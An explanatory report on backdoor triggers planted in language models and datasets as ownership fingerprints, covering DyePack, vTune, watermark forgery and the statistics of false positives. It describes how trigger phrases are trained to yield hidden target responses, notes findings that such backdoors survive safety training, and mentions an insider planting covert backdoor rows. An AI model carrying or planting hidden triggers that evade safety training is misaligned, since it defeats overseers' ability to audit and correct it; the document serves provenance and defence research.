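# Backdoor triggers as fingerprints in instruction-tuned language models, and how they fare under safety training

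## What a trigger fingerprint is and what it is used to prove

A trigger fingerprint is a hidden rule that someone plants in a language model to recognise that model, or its training data, later. The rule ties a trigger (a word, phrase or pattern in the input) to a target response that the model would be very unlikely to give otherwise. Anyone who knows the trigger can send it to a suspect model and check whether the target response comes back. Security researchers call such a rule a backdoor, and they first studied it as an attack in which the model behaves normally until the trigger appears, then gives the output that the attacker chose. A fingerprint uses the same mechanism and differs only in who planted it and why.

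### A small example

Developers first train a language model on a large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. In instruction tuning, they then train it on examples that each pair an instruction with the response they want, so that it answers requests instead of only continuing text. A few extra examples at this stage are enough to plant a backdoor.

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DyePack*, give an example built on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with ten options each. Two of its training rows look like this:

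| Row | Input | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A question about the horsepower of a motor, with options A to J | J, the correct answer |
| Marked | The same question and options, followed by "(Trust your intuition-select one!)" | A, whether or not it is correct |

They replaced a tenth of the rows with marked ones and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta, on the mixture for a single pass. Before this training, the model chose the target option on 9.2% of the questions that carried the phrase, about the rate expected from guessing among ten options. Afterwards it chose the target option on 97.5% of them. This percentage is the activation rate, the share of prompts containing the trigger that produce the target response. A tester also sends questions without the phrase. A model with a working backdoor answers those on their content, so the difference between the two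 sets of replies reveals the rule. A clean model, one whose training never included the marked rows, may still favour option A. The probability that such a model passes the test is the false positive rate.

### Training that comes after the trigger

Few models stay as their publisher released them, so a trigger's value as a fingerprint depends on how later training affects it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model further on example prompts and the responses the trainer wants. Instruction tuning is one use of SFT. Preference training uses judgements about which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to those judgements and then adjust the language model, often with an algorithm called PPO, so that its responses score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the compared pairs,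 without a reward model. The survey *Unique Security and Privacy Threats of Large Language Models* (2024) treats instruction tuning and "alignment tuning" as separate ways to customise a model, each with its own backdoor attacks, and names RLHF as the standard method for alignment tuning.

Safety training is any SFT, preference training or adversarial training (training on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour) that developers use to try to make a model refuse harmful requests and behave well.

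Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. It leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W, giving W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million values, while a LoRA of rank 8 trains 65,536. Many people who adapt an open model use LoRA, so a fingerprint's owner has to take it into account.

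### From attack to mark of origin

The attack came out of worries about outsourced training. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays someone else to train an image classifier and accepts it if it scores well on held-out images. They built a classifier for American street signs that classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever it had a sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point, so the classifier would have passed the customer's check. They then retrained the network to recognise Swedish signs. The backdoor survived the retraining and reduced accuracy by 25% on average when the trigger was present.

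Six months later, *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) proposed that a model's maker should plant a backdoor in it as proof of ownership. The paper's definition, which also fits later work on language models, uses a set T of trigger inputs and a function T_L that assigns each of them a wrong label. A model M is backdoored if it gives the correct label on ordinary inputs and the label assigned by T_L on inputs in T, with a failure probability of at most ε in each case. The backdoor is strong if, among other conditions, someone who doesn't know T can't remove it and keep the model accurate with much less work than training a new model would take.

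The trigger set consisted of 100 abstract images, each assigned a random label. Marked classifiers returned the assigned label for all 100. An unmarked classifier did so for 7.0% of the images on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, and 1.0% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. The mark barely changed test accuracy on CIFAR-10 (93.42% without it, 93.81% with it). After retraining for a different image dataset, the CIFAR-10 model still returned the assigned label for 72% of the trigger images, and the CIFAR-100 model for 62%. The new task had its own labels, so the researchers had to restore the original output layer before running this test. A language model usually keeps its vocabulary through fine-tuning, so its owner can skip that step.

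Adi and colleagues also saw that someone could falsely claim to own another party's model by collecting inputs it gets wrong and calling them triggers after the fact. They therefore required the owner to publish a cryptographic commitment beforehand, a sealed record of triggers and labels that the owner can open later but cannot alter.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Open-sourced Dataset Protection via Backdoor Watermarking*, put the mark in the training data instead of the model. They stamped a small white square or a black line on 5% of the images in a public dataset and relabelled those images to one class. To test a suspect model, they compared the probability it gave that class with and without the stamp. The test detected the mark in every trial, even in a network whose activation rate was only 74%, but they tried it only on marked models. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box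 Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking*, also tested unmarked models and wrong triggers and got no false positives. They extended the method to text, using trigger words and sentences in film reviews and encyclopaedia entries, and got activation rates near 100%. *CoProtector* (2021) applied the idea to open-source code.

The text models in the 2022 study were classifiers that chose from a fixed list of labels. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that generative models were harder to fingerprint because they had trouble associating short triggers such as "cf" with a target, fine-tuning easily erased the association, and training it in often hurt performance. The paper instead used a trigger written as an instruction, with a long string of mixed Chinese and Japanese characters and other fragments followed by the word FINGERPRINT. The model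 was trained to respond to it with the Japanese word for hedgehog. The whole training set was ten such pairs and fifty ordinary examples.

### Four claims that rest on a trigger

People now ask triggers to support four different claims, and the position of the tester changes from one to the next.

| Claim | Who plants the trigger, and where | Who tests | What the tester can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
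| This model derives from mine | The publisher, in the weights before release | The publisher | Prompts and replies, sometimes the weights |
| Someone trained this model on my dataset | The dataset's owner, in a small share of the rows | The dataset's owner | Prompts and replies, sometimes probabilities |
| This model's training included a benchmark's test questions | The benchmark's maker, among the questions | The maker, or whoever runs the leaderboard | Answers only |
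| This provider did fine-tune on the data I sent | The customer, in the data | The customer | Prompts and replies |

Black-box access means being able to send prompts and read responses without seeing weights or probabilities. All of these testers have at least this access, and often they have no more.

*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes two disputes from 2024 over where a model came from. In the first, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu, and the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that it was an internal model that a business partner's employee had leaked. In the second, the Llama3-V team released a model derived from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 without credit and withdrew it after public scrutiny. Both cases ended in an admission, but a fingerprint is meant for cases where nobody admits where the model came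 from.

Comparing weights directly is an unreliable way to tell whether one model was fine-tuned from another, according to measurements in *Instructional Fingerprinting*. The average distance between the weights of Llama 2 7B and those of three unrelated models of the same size ranged from 115 to 145. For models fine-tuned from Llama 2, the distance ranged from 0.7 to 189, so no threshold separates the two groups. The comparison also requires access to the weights, which a company need not reveal if it offers its model only through a paid interface.

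Attackers may also want to know whether one model descends from another. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) studies how the publisher of an open model could extract the private data that others later use to fine-tune it. The publisher first has to identify which models descend from its own, so it adds fifty rows to its training data that pair "asdfg" with "qqqqq". It then sends "asdfg" to a model a hundred times and counts the replies that match "qqqqq".

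Li and colleagues stress in their 2022 paper that a model's publisher controls the whole training process, whereas a dataset's owner can only edit rows before release and query a suspect model afterwards. They acknowledge that their method is less effective when the suspect model returns only its predicted label. Activation of the trigger is also evidence only that the dataset was used somewhere in the model's history, not of who used it. If one company trains on a marked dataset and a second company fine-tunes the resulting model, the second company's model may carry the mark even though that company never touched the data.

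Benchmark contamination is a form of dataset use that does unusually direct harm. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, one pass of training on the unmodified test questions raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's score on them from 16.1% to 47.5%. Web-crawled training text often includes benchmark questions without anyone noticing, so a working trigger is evidence of exposure but not of intent. A false alarm would still damage a developer's reputation. Cheng and colleagues calculate that with a single trigger and ten options, a clean model could be flagged 10% of the time, so they use several triggers with randomly chosen targets, which lets them compute the false positive rate.

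A trigger can also test whether a provider fine-tuned a model as promised. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs Through Backdooring* (Zhang, Pal and colleagues, 2024) considers a provider who claims to fine-tune a model for each customer but sends everyone the same base model. The customer mixes a few backdoor rows into the training data and tries the trigger on the returned model. The workshop version, *vTune* (Zhang, Potti and Goldblum, 2024), reports that this usually costs one to three dollars, with as few as 1,600 extra tokens and no more than ten queries. A working trigger clears the provider and one that fails raises suspicion, so a false positive clears a dishonest provider rather than accusing an honest one. The test shows only that the backdoor rows were used in training, so in principle a provider who could identify them might train on little else and still pass.

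*Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2020) describes an older test in which a working trigger instead counts against the provider. Users plant private backdoors in the data they hand over, later ask the provider to delete that data, and treat a trigger that still works as evidence that the provider did not delete it. *VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses cryptography to check the fine-tuning claim, through zero-knowledge proofs that let a provider show it carried out a computation correctly without disclosing the private inputs.

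### Planted marks, intrinsic marks and watermarked text

Not every fingerprint involves a trigger, and the term's meaning has changed. Xu and colleagues note that "model fingerprinting" once referred only to methods that leave the model unchanged, while planting a backdoor counted as watermarking, the word Adi and colleagues used. Many recent papers call the planted backdoor a fingerprint. Xu and colleagues use "fingerprint" for both, distinguishing invasive fingerprints, which someone adds by changing the weights, from intrinsic fingerprints, which an examiner derives from the model's existing parameters, its internal activations, its replies to a fixed set of probes, or its reactions to specially designed inputs. An intrinsic fingerprint requires no change to the model, so it works on models already in circulation. An invasive fingerprint gives the owner a secret to commit to in advance,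 and it can be planted in a dataset as well as in a model.

A text watermark is a statistical bias in the words a model generates, which lets someone holding a passage tell whether the model wrote it, whereas a trigger fingerprint is used to test where a model came from. The two overlap in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), which trains a model to produce a watermark-like signal when the conversation turns to a chosen subject, such as health. The owner tests for the signal by asking many questions about that subject. The subject acts as the trigger and the statistical signal as the target response.

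### Why owners and safety teams want opposite things

Persistence is the share of the activation rate that remains after further training. Owners value a fingerprint mainly for its persistence. *Instructional Fingerprinting* requires that a model still give the target response after being fine-tuned on an arbitrary dataset unknown to the publisher. For a safety team, a hidden trigger that survives training is a fault that the team's methods failed to fix.

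*Instructional Fingerprinting* cites the *Sleeper Agents* experiments (Hubinger et al., 2024) for the finding that backdoors planted through instructions resist later fine-tuning, and gives this as a reason to write its triggers as instructions. *PoTS* (2025), which proposes checking a model's training step by step for backdoors, cites the same experiments as a warning that SFT and RLHF may leave a backdoor in place.

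Tools for finding triggers make the conflict worse. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an auditor the suspect model's weights, the base model and five clean fine-tunes of that base for comparison. The auditor is not allowed to run the suspect model and has no hint that it contains a backdoor. The auditor would not be able to determine from these materials whether a trigger was a licence mark or sabotage.

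The owner of a fingerprint can check for it by sending the trigger and counting the fingerprint replies, but a safety team looking for a backdoor usually does not know the trigger. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a malicious employee at a fine-tuning provider who adds backdoor rows to a customer's training set and removes them after training. The customer cannot detect the behaviour as long as the trigger stays secret.

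## Statistical theory of what activations prove about training data

When a trigger works on a suspect model, the owner of a marked dataset wants to conclude that someone trained the model on the dataset. The strength of that conclusion depends on the test's false positive rate, which nobody can calculate for most tests of training data. But if the owner chose the target responses at random, the owner can calculate the rate exactly, without knowing anything about the suspect model.

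### Why ordinary membership inference falls short

Membership inference is the usual way to test whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Most methods look for an unusually low loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts the text. A newspaper might offer a model's very low loss on one of its articles as evidence that the model was trained on it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that such evidence cannot support an accusation against a commercial model, because nobody knows what the loss would have been if the model had not been trained on the article.

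Proving that a model was trained on a text x can be framed as a hypothesis test. In this setup, a developer collects a dataset containing x and tosses a fair coin to decide whether to delete x before training. The null hypothesis is that the developer deleted it. The tester picks a statistic, such as the loss on x, and a range of values that will count as proof. The false positive rate is the probability that a model trained without x gives a value in that range. Estimating it directly means training many models without x and testing each one. Researchers can do this with small models of their own. For a commercial model, they don't know the training set or the procedure, and they could not afford to repeat the training even if they did.

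Some researchers therefore measure the loss on text that the model cannot have seen, such as articles published after its training data ends. Newer articles mention newer events, so the model's loss on them may be higher for that reason alone. Zhang and colleagues show that the comparison can mislead even without a difference in date. Suppose that half of the models trained without x have a loss of 0 on x and the other half have a loss of 1, while all of them have a loss of 1 on every other unseen article. A tester who treats any loss below 0.5 as proof of training on x would wrongly conclude that half of these models were trained on it, but would find no false positives when checking the method on the other unseen articles.

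Choosing articles from just before and just after the cutoff date makes the two groups more alike. A study of OpenLLaMA, an open model with a cutoff of February 2023, used scientific papers from the month on either side. The method cannot be extended to much older papers. It may also fail for recent ones, because the developer could have collected that source long before the cutoff, leaving none of the tested papers in the training data.

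Another proposal is to compare a published work with its unpublished drafts. The final version usually reads better than the drafts, and publishing it changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. If a developer removed every excerpt of the novels from the training data, the model would still train on encyclopaedia entries, reviews and fan writing about Harry Potter, so it would probably assign a higher probability to the real text than to a version about Leo Osborne.

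### Why a random mark escapes the objection

The owner can avoid the problem by making a random choice before releasing the data. Suppose a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to an article, chosen from a billion equally likely possibilities. It later ranks the possible numbers by a suspect model's loss on each. If the model had no contact with the article, the true number is no more likely than any other to rank first.

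Zhang and colleagues derive a bound on the false positive rate. The owner draws one of |X| candidates uniformly at random, independently of the model, and accuses only if that candidate is among the k with the lowest loss under the model. For any clean model, the chance that the owner drew one of those k candidates is at most k/|X|. Because the bound holds for every clean model, nobody has to train more models to estimate the false positive rate. If the owner accuses only when the drawn candidate ranks in the lowest 1%, the false positive rate is at most 1%.

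A clean model may happen to favour one number. If the owner drew that number, they would wrongly accuse the model, but the bound already includes the chance of this happening.

The bound requires a random draw and a clean model that is independent of it. The Harry Potter example shows that publication can break this independence. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend hiding a meaningless string, which they call a canary, in the code of a web page. A program that collects web pages would pick it up, but a human reader would be unlikely to see it and repeat it elsewhere.

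They also accept text watermarks as sound evidence, because a watermark's secret key is also a random draw. They accept long passages that the model reproduces word for word too, and bound the false positive rate for these at roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. This bound is much less exact than the one for canaries because nobody can count the plausible continuations.

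### DyePack's theorem

Ranking canaries by loss requires access to the model's probabilities. DyePack, the benchmark test by Cheng and colleagues, applies the same idea to triggers and needs only the model's answers. The benchmark's maker chooses B triggers and sorts all possible answers into K groups. In a multiple-choice test with ten options, each option is a group, so K is 10. For each trigger, the maker independently draws one group as the target, with every group equally likely.

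After release, the tester sends the suspect model a set of questions for each trigger, all containing that trigger, and records which group the model chooses most often. The trigger counts as activated if that group is its target. Cheng and colleagues prove that for any clean model, the number of activated triggers follows Binomial(B, 1/K), the distribution of the number of successes in B independent attempts, each with probability 1/K of success.

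The proof is short:

1. A clean model had no contact with the targets, so its answers contain no information about them. Even after the tester has seen the answers, each target is still equally likely to be any of the K groups, independently of the other targets.
2. The answers determine the model's most frequent group for each trigger. A random target matches that group with probability 1/K.
3. The targets are independent, so the matches are too, and their number is binomial.

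The proof holds whatever answers the model tends to give. A model that always answers A will activate every trigger whose target is A. With eight triggers and targets chosen at random from ten options, it activates 0.8 triggers on average. If the benchmark's maker had chosen A as the target for all eight, the same model would activate all of them without any training on the benchmark.

Cheng and colleagues also use the method for open-ended questions, where the groups are very uneven. Nine of the ten groups consist of replies that start with a set phrase, such as "I love questions like this!", and the tenth contains all other replies. A clean model's replies nearly all fall in the tenth group, but the model still has only a one-in-ten chance of matching each random target.

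The false positive rate for a threshold of τ activated triggers is the sum, for i from τ to B, of C(B, i) × (1/K)^i × (1 − 1/K)^(B − i), where C(B, i) is the number of ways to choose i triggers out of B. For ten options, eight triggers and a threshold of seven, the calculation is:

- exactly seven activated: 8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 = 7.2 × 10⁻⁷
- all eight activated: 0.1⁸ = 0.1 × 10⁻⁷
- at least seven activated: 7.3 × 10⁻⁷, or 7.3 in ten million

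Counting the possible draws gives the same answer. There are 10⁸ ways to assign one of ten targets to each of eight triggers. Given a clean model's answers, one assignment matches on all eight triggers, and 72 match on exactly seven, because any of the eight triggers could fail with any of nine wrong targets. So 73 of the 10⁸ assignments match on at least seven triggers, which is the canary bound with k = 73 and 10⁸ candidates.

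The threshold matters as much as the number of triggers. This table applies the formula to ten options and to 1,000 clean models.

| Triggers | Activated triggers needed for an accusation | False positive rate | Expected false accusations among 1,000 clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 19% | 190 |
| 2 | 2 | 1% | 10 |
| 8 | 1 | 57% | 570 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.50% | 5 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.000073% | 0.00073 |
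| 8 | 8 | 0.000001% | 0.00001 |

For four activated triggers out of eight, Cheng and colleagues print 5.02%, but their formula gives 0.502%.

The expected numbers are averages over possible draws of the targets. In practice, the maker draws the targets once and tests every model against them, so false accusations can occur together. If there are two triggers, both must activate, and all 1,000 clean models output the same options, a draw has a 1 in 100 chance of producing 1,000 false accusations and otherwise produces none. With eight triggers and a threshold of seven, the chance of any false accusation among the 1,000 models is at most 0.00073, or about 1 in 1,400, however similar the models are.

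### Activated triggers and the activation rate

The activation rate is the share of prompts on which a model chooses the target option, while DyePack's theorem concerns the number of activated triggers. A trigger counts as activated if the target is the model's most frequent choice, which can happen at a fairly low activation rate. Suppose a model answers 100 questions carrying one trigger, choosing the target 19 times and each of the other nine options nine times. The trigger counts as activated, although the activation rate is only 19%. If the model had chosen the target 45 times and one other option 55 times, the trigger would not count.

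Asking more questions with the same trigger does not lower the guaranteed false positive rate. The sharp rise in Llama-2-7B-Chat's activation rate after training counts as only one activated trigger out of one, with a false positive rate of 10%. A clean model with a strong bias toward option A would show the same bias on a thousand more questions. The rise is convincing because the researchers also tested the same model before training, which a tester with an unfamiliar model cannot do.

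The 2022 dataset test by Li and colleagues, which compares a model's output with and without the stamp, lacks this kind of guarantee. It applies a paired t-test over images, using a single target label that the owner chooses. A very small p-value is strong evidence that the stamp affects this model's output. It does not give the probability that a clean model would react to the stamp in the same way, because the test randomly samples images, not models or targets. Li and colleagues found no false positives among their unmarked models, which is useful evidence, but only about the models they tried.

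### vTune's test

vTune, by Zhang and colleagues at the company Ritual and Columbia University, lets a customer check that a provider fine-tuned a model on the customer's data. The replies are free text, so there is no short list of K options from which to draw a target. The customer instead asks a language model, the generator, to produce an unusual phrase S as the target response. The customer then adds one trigger to N prompts and puts S at the start of the reply to each of them. After training, the customer sends prompts with the trigger and accepts the provider's claim if at least a share r of the replies begin with S. The main experiments set r to 10%.

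The calculation considers a provider who did not use the planted rows but knows the generator, its instructions and the length of S. This provider's best single guess is the phrase the generator is most likely to produce, which has probability p_upper. The null hypothesis is that the returned model always gives this phrase. vTune treats the N replies as independent attempts and bounds the false positive rate by the probability of at least rN successes under Binomial(N, p_upper).

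Under this null hypothesis, the attempts are not independent. The customer drew S once and used it in every planted row, so all N replies match if the provider guessed S, and none match otherwise. The probability of passing is therefore p_upper, however many prompts the customer sends. If p_upper is 1% and the customer requires five matches out of ten, the binomial formula gives a probability of about 2.4 in a hundred million, but the actual probability is 1 in 100.

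A provider could do slightly better by returning different guesses for different prompts. It passes only if it returns the correct guess on at least a share r of the prompts, and at most 1/r guesses can each cover that many. Its probability of passing is therefore at most p_upper/r, or ten times p_upper when r is 10%.

According to an appendix to the vTune paper, requiring more matches helps only when the replies are "not fully dependent". The paper's p-values for its seven datasets range from about 10⁻³³ to below 10⁻⁴⁵. They appear to be estimates of p_upper itself, so replacing the binomial formula would not change them.

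Another weakness is that the estimates of p_upper may be too low, while the test requires a number that p_upper is sure not to exceed. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) gives about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token phrases, far too many to search, so the researchers drew 1,600 phrases for each dataset and took the highest probability they found. The highest value in a sample cannot exceed the highest value overall, so this method can underestimate p_upper but never overestimate it.

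The error could be large. If the generator's most likely phrase had a probability of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 1,600 would miss it 85% of the time. A sample of that size can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a phrase with a probability above about 0.2%. Zhang and colleagues leave an exact upper bound to future work. Their appendix gives the typical probability as both e⁻⁴⁰ (about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸) and 10⁻⁴⁰.

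A customer could avoid the estimate by writing a list of a million different phrases and drawing the target response from it uniformly at random. Any guess would then match with a probability of at most one in a million. Canaries rely on the same reasoning.

### What an activation leaves open

A low false positive rate makes coincidence an unlikely explanation for the activations, but it does not establish that the developer used the whole dataset, meant to use it, or obtained it from its owner.

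The vTune paper considers a provider who trains on a random part of a 10,000-row dataset with 50 planted rows. If the customer requires half of the planted prompts to produce the planted response, the paper calculates that the provider must use about 35% of the data for a 1% chance of passing. The calculation assumes that a planted prompt works only if the provider trained on that row. However, all 50 rows share one trigger and one response, and five planted rows were enough to teach the backdoor in the paper's trials with a small model and a recipe dataset. A model that has learned the backdoor would probably respond to the other planted prompts too. A random tenth of the data contains at least five planted rows a little over half the time, so a provider who trained on only that much might well pass. The test also cannot distinguish full fine-tuning from LoRA or confirm the number of passes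 over the data.

DyePack's theorem applies to any model that is independent of the random targets, so a high count is evidence against independence but doesn't show how the dependence arose. Someone may have copied the marked questions into another dataset or posted them on a forum. A developer may have trained on another model's output that included the triggers and their target responses, or started from a model that already carried the mark. An investigator needs other evidence to tell these apart, such as records of where the developer's data came from, which may also show intent.

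vTune's false positive rate also applies only to a provider who has to guess S. Once a provider has found the planted rows in the customer's file, p_upper no longer describes the chance of passing.

### Why silence proves little

None of these calculations limits the false negative rate, the probability that a model trained on the marked data passes as clean. Cheng and colleagues state that DyePack is not guaranteed to detect every contaminated model, because detection depends on how well the model learned the backdoor. The training data may have included too few marked rows or repeated them too few times, someone may have filtered them out, or later training may have weakened the backdoor.

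vTune has the same limitation, with different consequences. One small model in its experiments showed no activations after the first pass over a mathematics dataset and an activation rate of 86% after the fourth. An honest provider who trained for one pass would have failed the test. The vTune paper accordingly warns that a failed test does not show that the provider left the planted rows unused.

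A negative test result can be weak evidence that a developer did not train on a dataset. Suppose a tester thinks there is an even chance that the developer did, and the test catches 60% of such cases and almost never flags a clean model. Of 1,000 such developers, 500 trained on the data, and the test misses 200 of them. Almost all of the 500 clean models also test negative. About 200 of the 700 models that test negative were therefore trained on the data, so a negative result lowers the probability of training only from 50% to 29%.

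### A false positive rate is not the probability of innocence

The false positive rate is the probability that the test flags a clean model as contaminated. Someone judging an accusation wants to know the probability that a flagged model is clean, which also depends on what fraction of the tested models are clean and what fraction of contaminated models the test catches.

Suppose a leaderboard has 1,000 models, ten of which were trained on the benchmark, and a test detects 90% of contaminated models. If the test uses two triggers and requires both to activate, its false positive rate is 1%. It is expected to flag nine contaminated models and 9.9 of the 990 clean ones, so about 52% of the flagged models would be clean.

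In general, Bayes' theorem gives the odds that an accused model is clean as:

(clean models ÷ contaminated models) × (false positive rate ÷ detection rate)

In this example the odds of innocence are 99 × (0.01 ÷ 0.9), or 1.1 to 1. With eight triggers, a threshold of seven and the same detection rate, they fall to about 1 to 12,500. That is strong evidence, but mistaking the false positive rate of 7.3 in ten million for the probability of innocence would make it look about 110 times stronger.

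When p-values are this small, the main concern is mistakes outside the calculation. A tester might load the wrong model, use the wrong list of targets or overlook a copy of the dataset. If such mistakes happen in even one in a thousand tests, they are far more likely than chance to cause a false accusation. A p-value of 10⁻⁴⁰ therefore gives a judge little more assurance than one of 10⁻⁷.

### Forged triggers and prior commitment

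When the owner of a dataset shows that a model reacts to the owner's hidden trigger, the accused developer might dispute the claim by presenting a different trigger that produces the same reaction. *Forging the Unforgeable* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on image classifiers.

The developer makes the forgery after the accusation, starting by finding the marked images in the published dataset. The researchers did this by looking for unusual high-frequency detail, and their detector was more than 99% accurate for five of the six marking methods and 90.2% accurate for the sixth. The developer then shows some of the marked images to the accused model to learn the target label, and trains a clean model on the rest of the dataset. Finally, the developer trains a small generator to produce a new pattern that has the same effect as the original on both models.

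The forged patterns worked about as well as the originals on two image datasets and two types of classifier. For a small block in the corner of the image, the p-values were 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁷³ for the original and 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁷³ for the forgery. For a faint line across the image, the original produced the target label 81.0% of the time and the forgery 86.9%. Some forgeries gave weaker results, but these were usually still far beyond the normal threshold for significance.

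Li and colleagues also prove that if two patterns have the same effect on a model, a test that looks only at the model's answers cannot distinguish them. This result matters only if a second such pattern can be found, so the argument depends mostly on the experiments, which cover only image datasets with a single mark. Forging a set of eight text triggers with different targets could be harder, but these experiments don't test that.

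The forgery creates doubt about which pattern came first. Li and colleagues point out that owners usually distribute datasets through an ordinary web link, which leaves no reliable record of when they created the mark. But the forgery does not offer an innocent explanation for the original result. The accused model still reacts to the owner's pattern, and the forged pattern works because the model has learned that backdoor.

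Owners can also cheat by choosing the secret targets after seeing the model's answers, as Adi and colleagues warned in 2018. If an owner took the options a clean model chose most often for eight phrases and presented them as the secret targets, all eight triggers would appear activated. The formula would give a false positive rate of one in a hundred million, but it would not apply, because the targets came from the model's answers instead of a random draw.

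The owner can address both problems by committing to the pattern in advance, as Adi and colleagues required for marked models. Before releasing the dataset, the owner draws the targets and records the triggers, targets, test questions and threshold for an accusation. The owner then computes a cryptographic hash of this record, a short code that changes if the record changes, and registers the hash with a trusted timestamping service or on a blockchain. The record should include a long random string, because otherwise a developer who knew the triggers could try all hundred million combinations of targets until one produced the published hash. In a dispute, the owner discloses the record and anyone can check it against the hash. A forged pattern would have a later date, and the owner could not have adjusted the targets to fit a model that did not yet exist.

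It is unclear how much weight a court would give such a test. The lawsuits that Zhang and colleagues cite in their paper on membership inference, including the *New York Times* case against OpenAI and Getty Images' case against Stability AI, concern material without planted triggers. Zhang and colleagues say that claimants in such cases typically show that a model can reproduce part of their work. Their paper and those on DyePack, vTune and forged watermarks report no ruling by a court or regulator on evidence from a planted trigger.

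## Experiments that plant triggers in a dataset and test the models trained on it

The theory of planted triggers gives no upper bound on how often a test misses a model that did train on the marked data. Researchers have to measure this rate by marking a dataset, training models on it and counting the activations. Most have tested each model right after this training, which is the easiest case for the dataset's owner. A few recent experiments added instruction tuning or preference training before the test, and their results differ widely.

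### Marked benchmark questions

Cheng and colleagues tested DyePack on three datasets. They used seven of the fourteen subject areas in MMLU-Pro and 10,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions with free-text responses. They also used Big-Bench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, keeping the 22 of its 27 categories that had a consistent multiple-choice format. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote eight triggers that would look natural after a quiz question, such as "Find the hidden gem!" The researchers replaced a tenth of the rows in each dataset with marked ones, divided among up to eight triggers. They then trained five open chat models, each with seven or eight billion weights, for one pass over the modified data.

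This table shows how many of the eight triggers activated in each model before and after training on the marked data.

| Model | MMLU-Pro: trained | MMLU-Pro: clean | Big-Bench-Hard: trained | Big-Bench-Hard: clean | Alpaca: trained | Alpaca: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
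| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 8 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemma-7B-it | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

No clean model activated more than one trigger, so a threshold of four out of eight would have separated every contaminated model from every clean one. Tests with fewer triggers were less reliable. With only one trigger on MMLU-Pro, the clean versions of Qwen and Mistral both activated it, so the test would have wrongly flagged two of the five clean models as contaminated. They chose the target on only 16% and 17% of the marked questions, but they chose no other option more often.

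The rise from 9.2% to 97.5% in the Llama-2 demonstration was typical of the contaminated models. On the two multiple-choice benchmarks, 46 of the 50 combinations of model and number of triggers had an activation rate above 95%, and the lowest rate was 77%. Llama-3.1 missed one of its eight triggers on MMLU-Pro. Its overall activation rate was 86%, close to the 87.5% expected if seven triggers always worked and the other never did, so it probably failed to learn that trigger at all.

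Llama-2 learned only four of the eight Alpaca triggers but all eight on Big-Bench-Hard. A shortage of marked rows does not explain the failure, because Alpaca had about 125 per trigger and Big-Bench-Hard only about 65. Starting a free-text reply with a set phrase may be harder to learn than choosing a letter, although the other four models learned to do this for every Alpaca trigger.

### Planted rows, passes and dilution

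vTune, the earlier test for fine-tuning services, used far fewer marked rows. Zhang and colleagues marked about 0.5% of the rows in six datasets and about 3% in a seventh, ShareGPT. They trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on each dataset with LoRA and recorded the activation rate after every pass.

| Dataset | Planted rows | Gemma 2B, one pass | Gemma 2B, five passes | Llama 2 7B, one pass | Llama 2 7B, five passes |
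|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RecipeNLG (recipes) | 50 of 10,000 | 64% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MathInstruct (mathematics) | 50 of 10,000 | 0% | 93% | 98% | 98% |
| ShareGPT (conversations) | 470 of 15,000 | 96% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 437 of 87,400 | 12% | 88% | 100% | 99% |
| XLSum (Japanese news summaries) | 36 of 7,200 | 0% | 61% | 0% | 36% |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 51 of 10,200 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
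| CodeFeedback (programming) | 50 of 10,050 | 0% | 92% | 0% | 60% |

The paper's appendix gives a final rate of 86% instead of 93% for Gemma 2B on MathInstruct. The base models never produced the target phrases, and the trained models did about as well on their ordinary tasks as models trained without marked rows.

After one pass, five of the fourteen combinations had an activation rate of zero. Zhang and colleagues report rates of 19% and 5% for the Japanese summaries after three passes, although they also write that every dataset had exceeded 50% by then. They suggest that the dataset's language may be responsible for the low rates. Extra passes could also weaken a trigger. On SQuAD, Gemma's rate fell from 100% after two passes to 88% after five, possibly because of overfitting.

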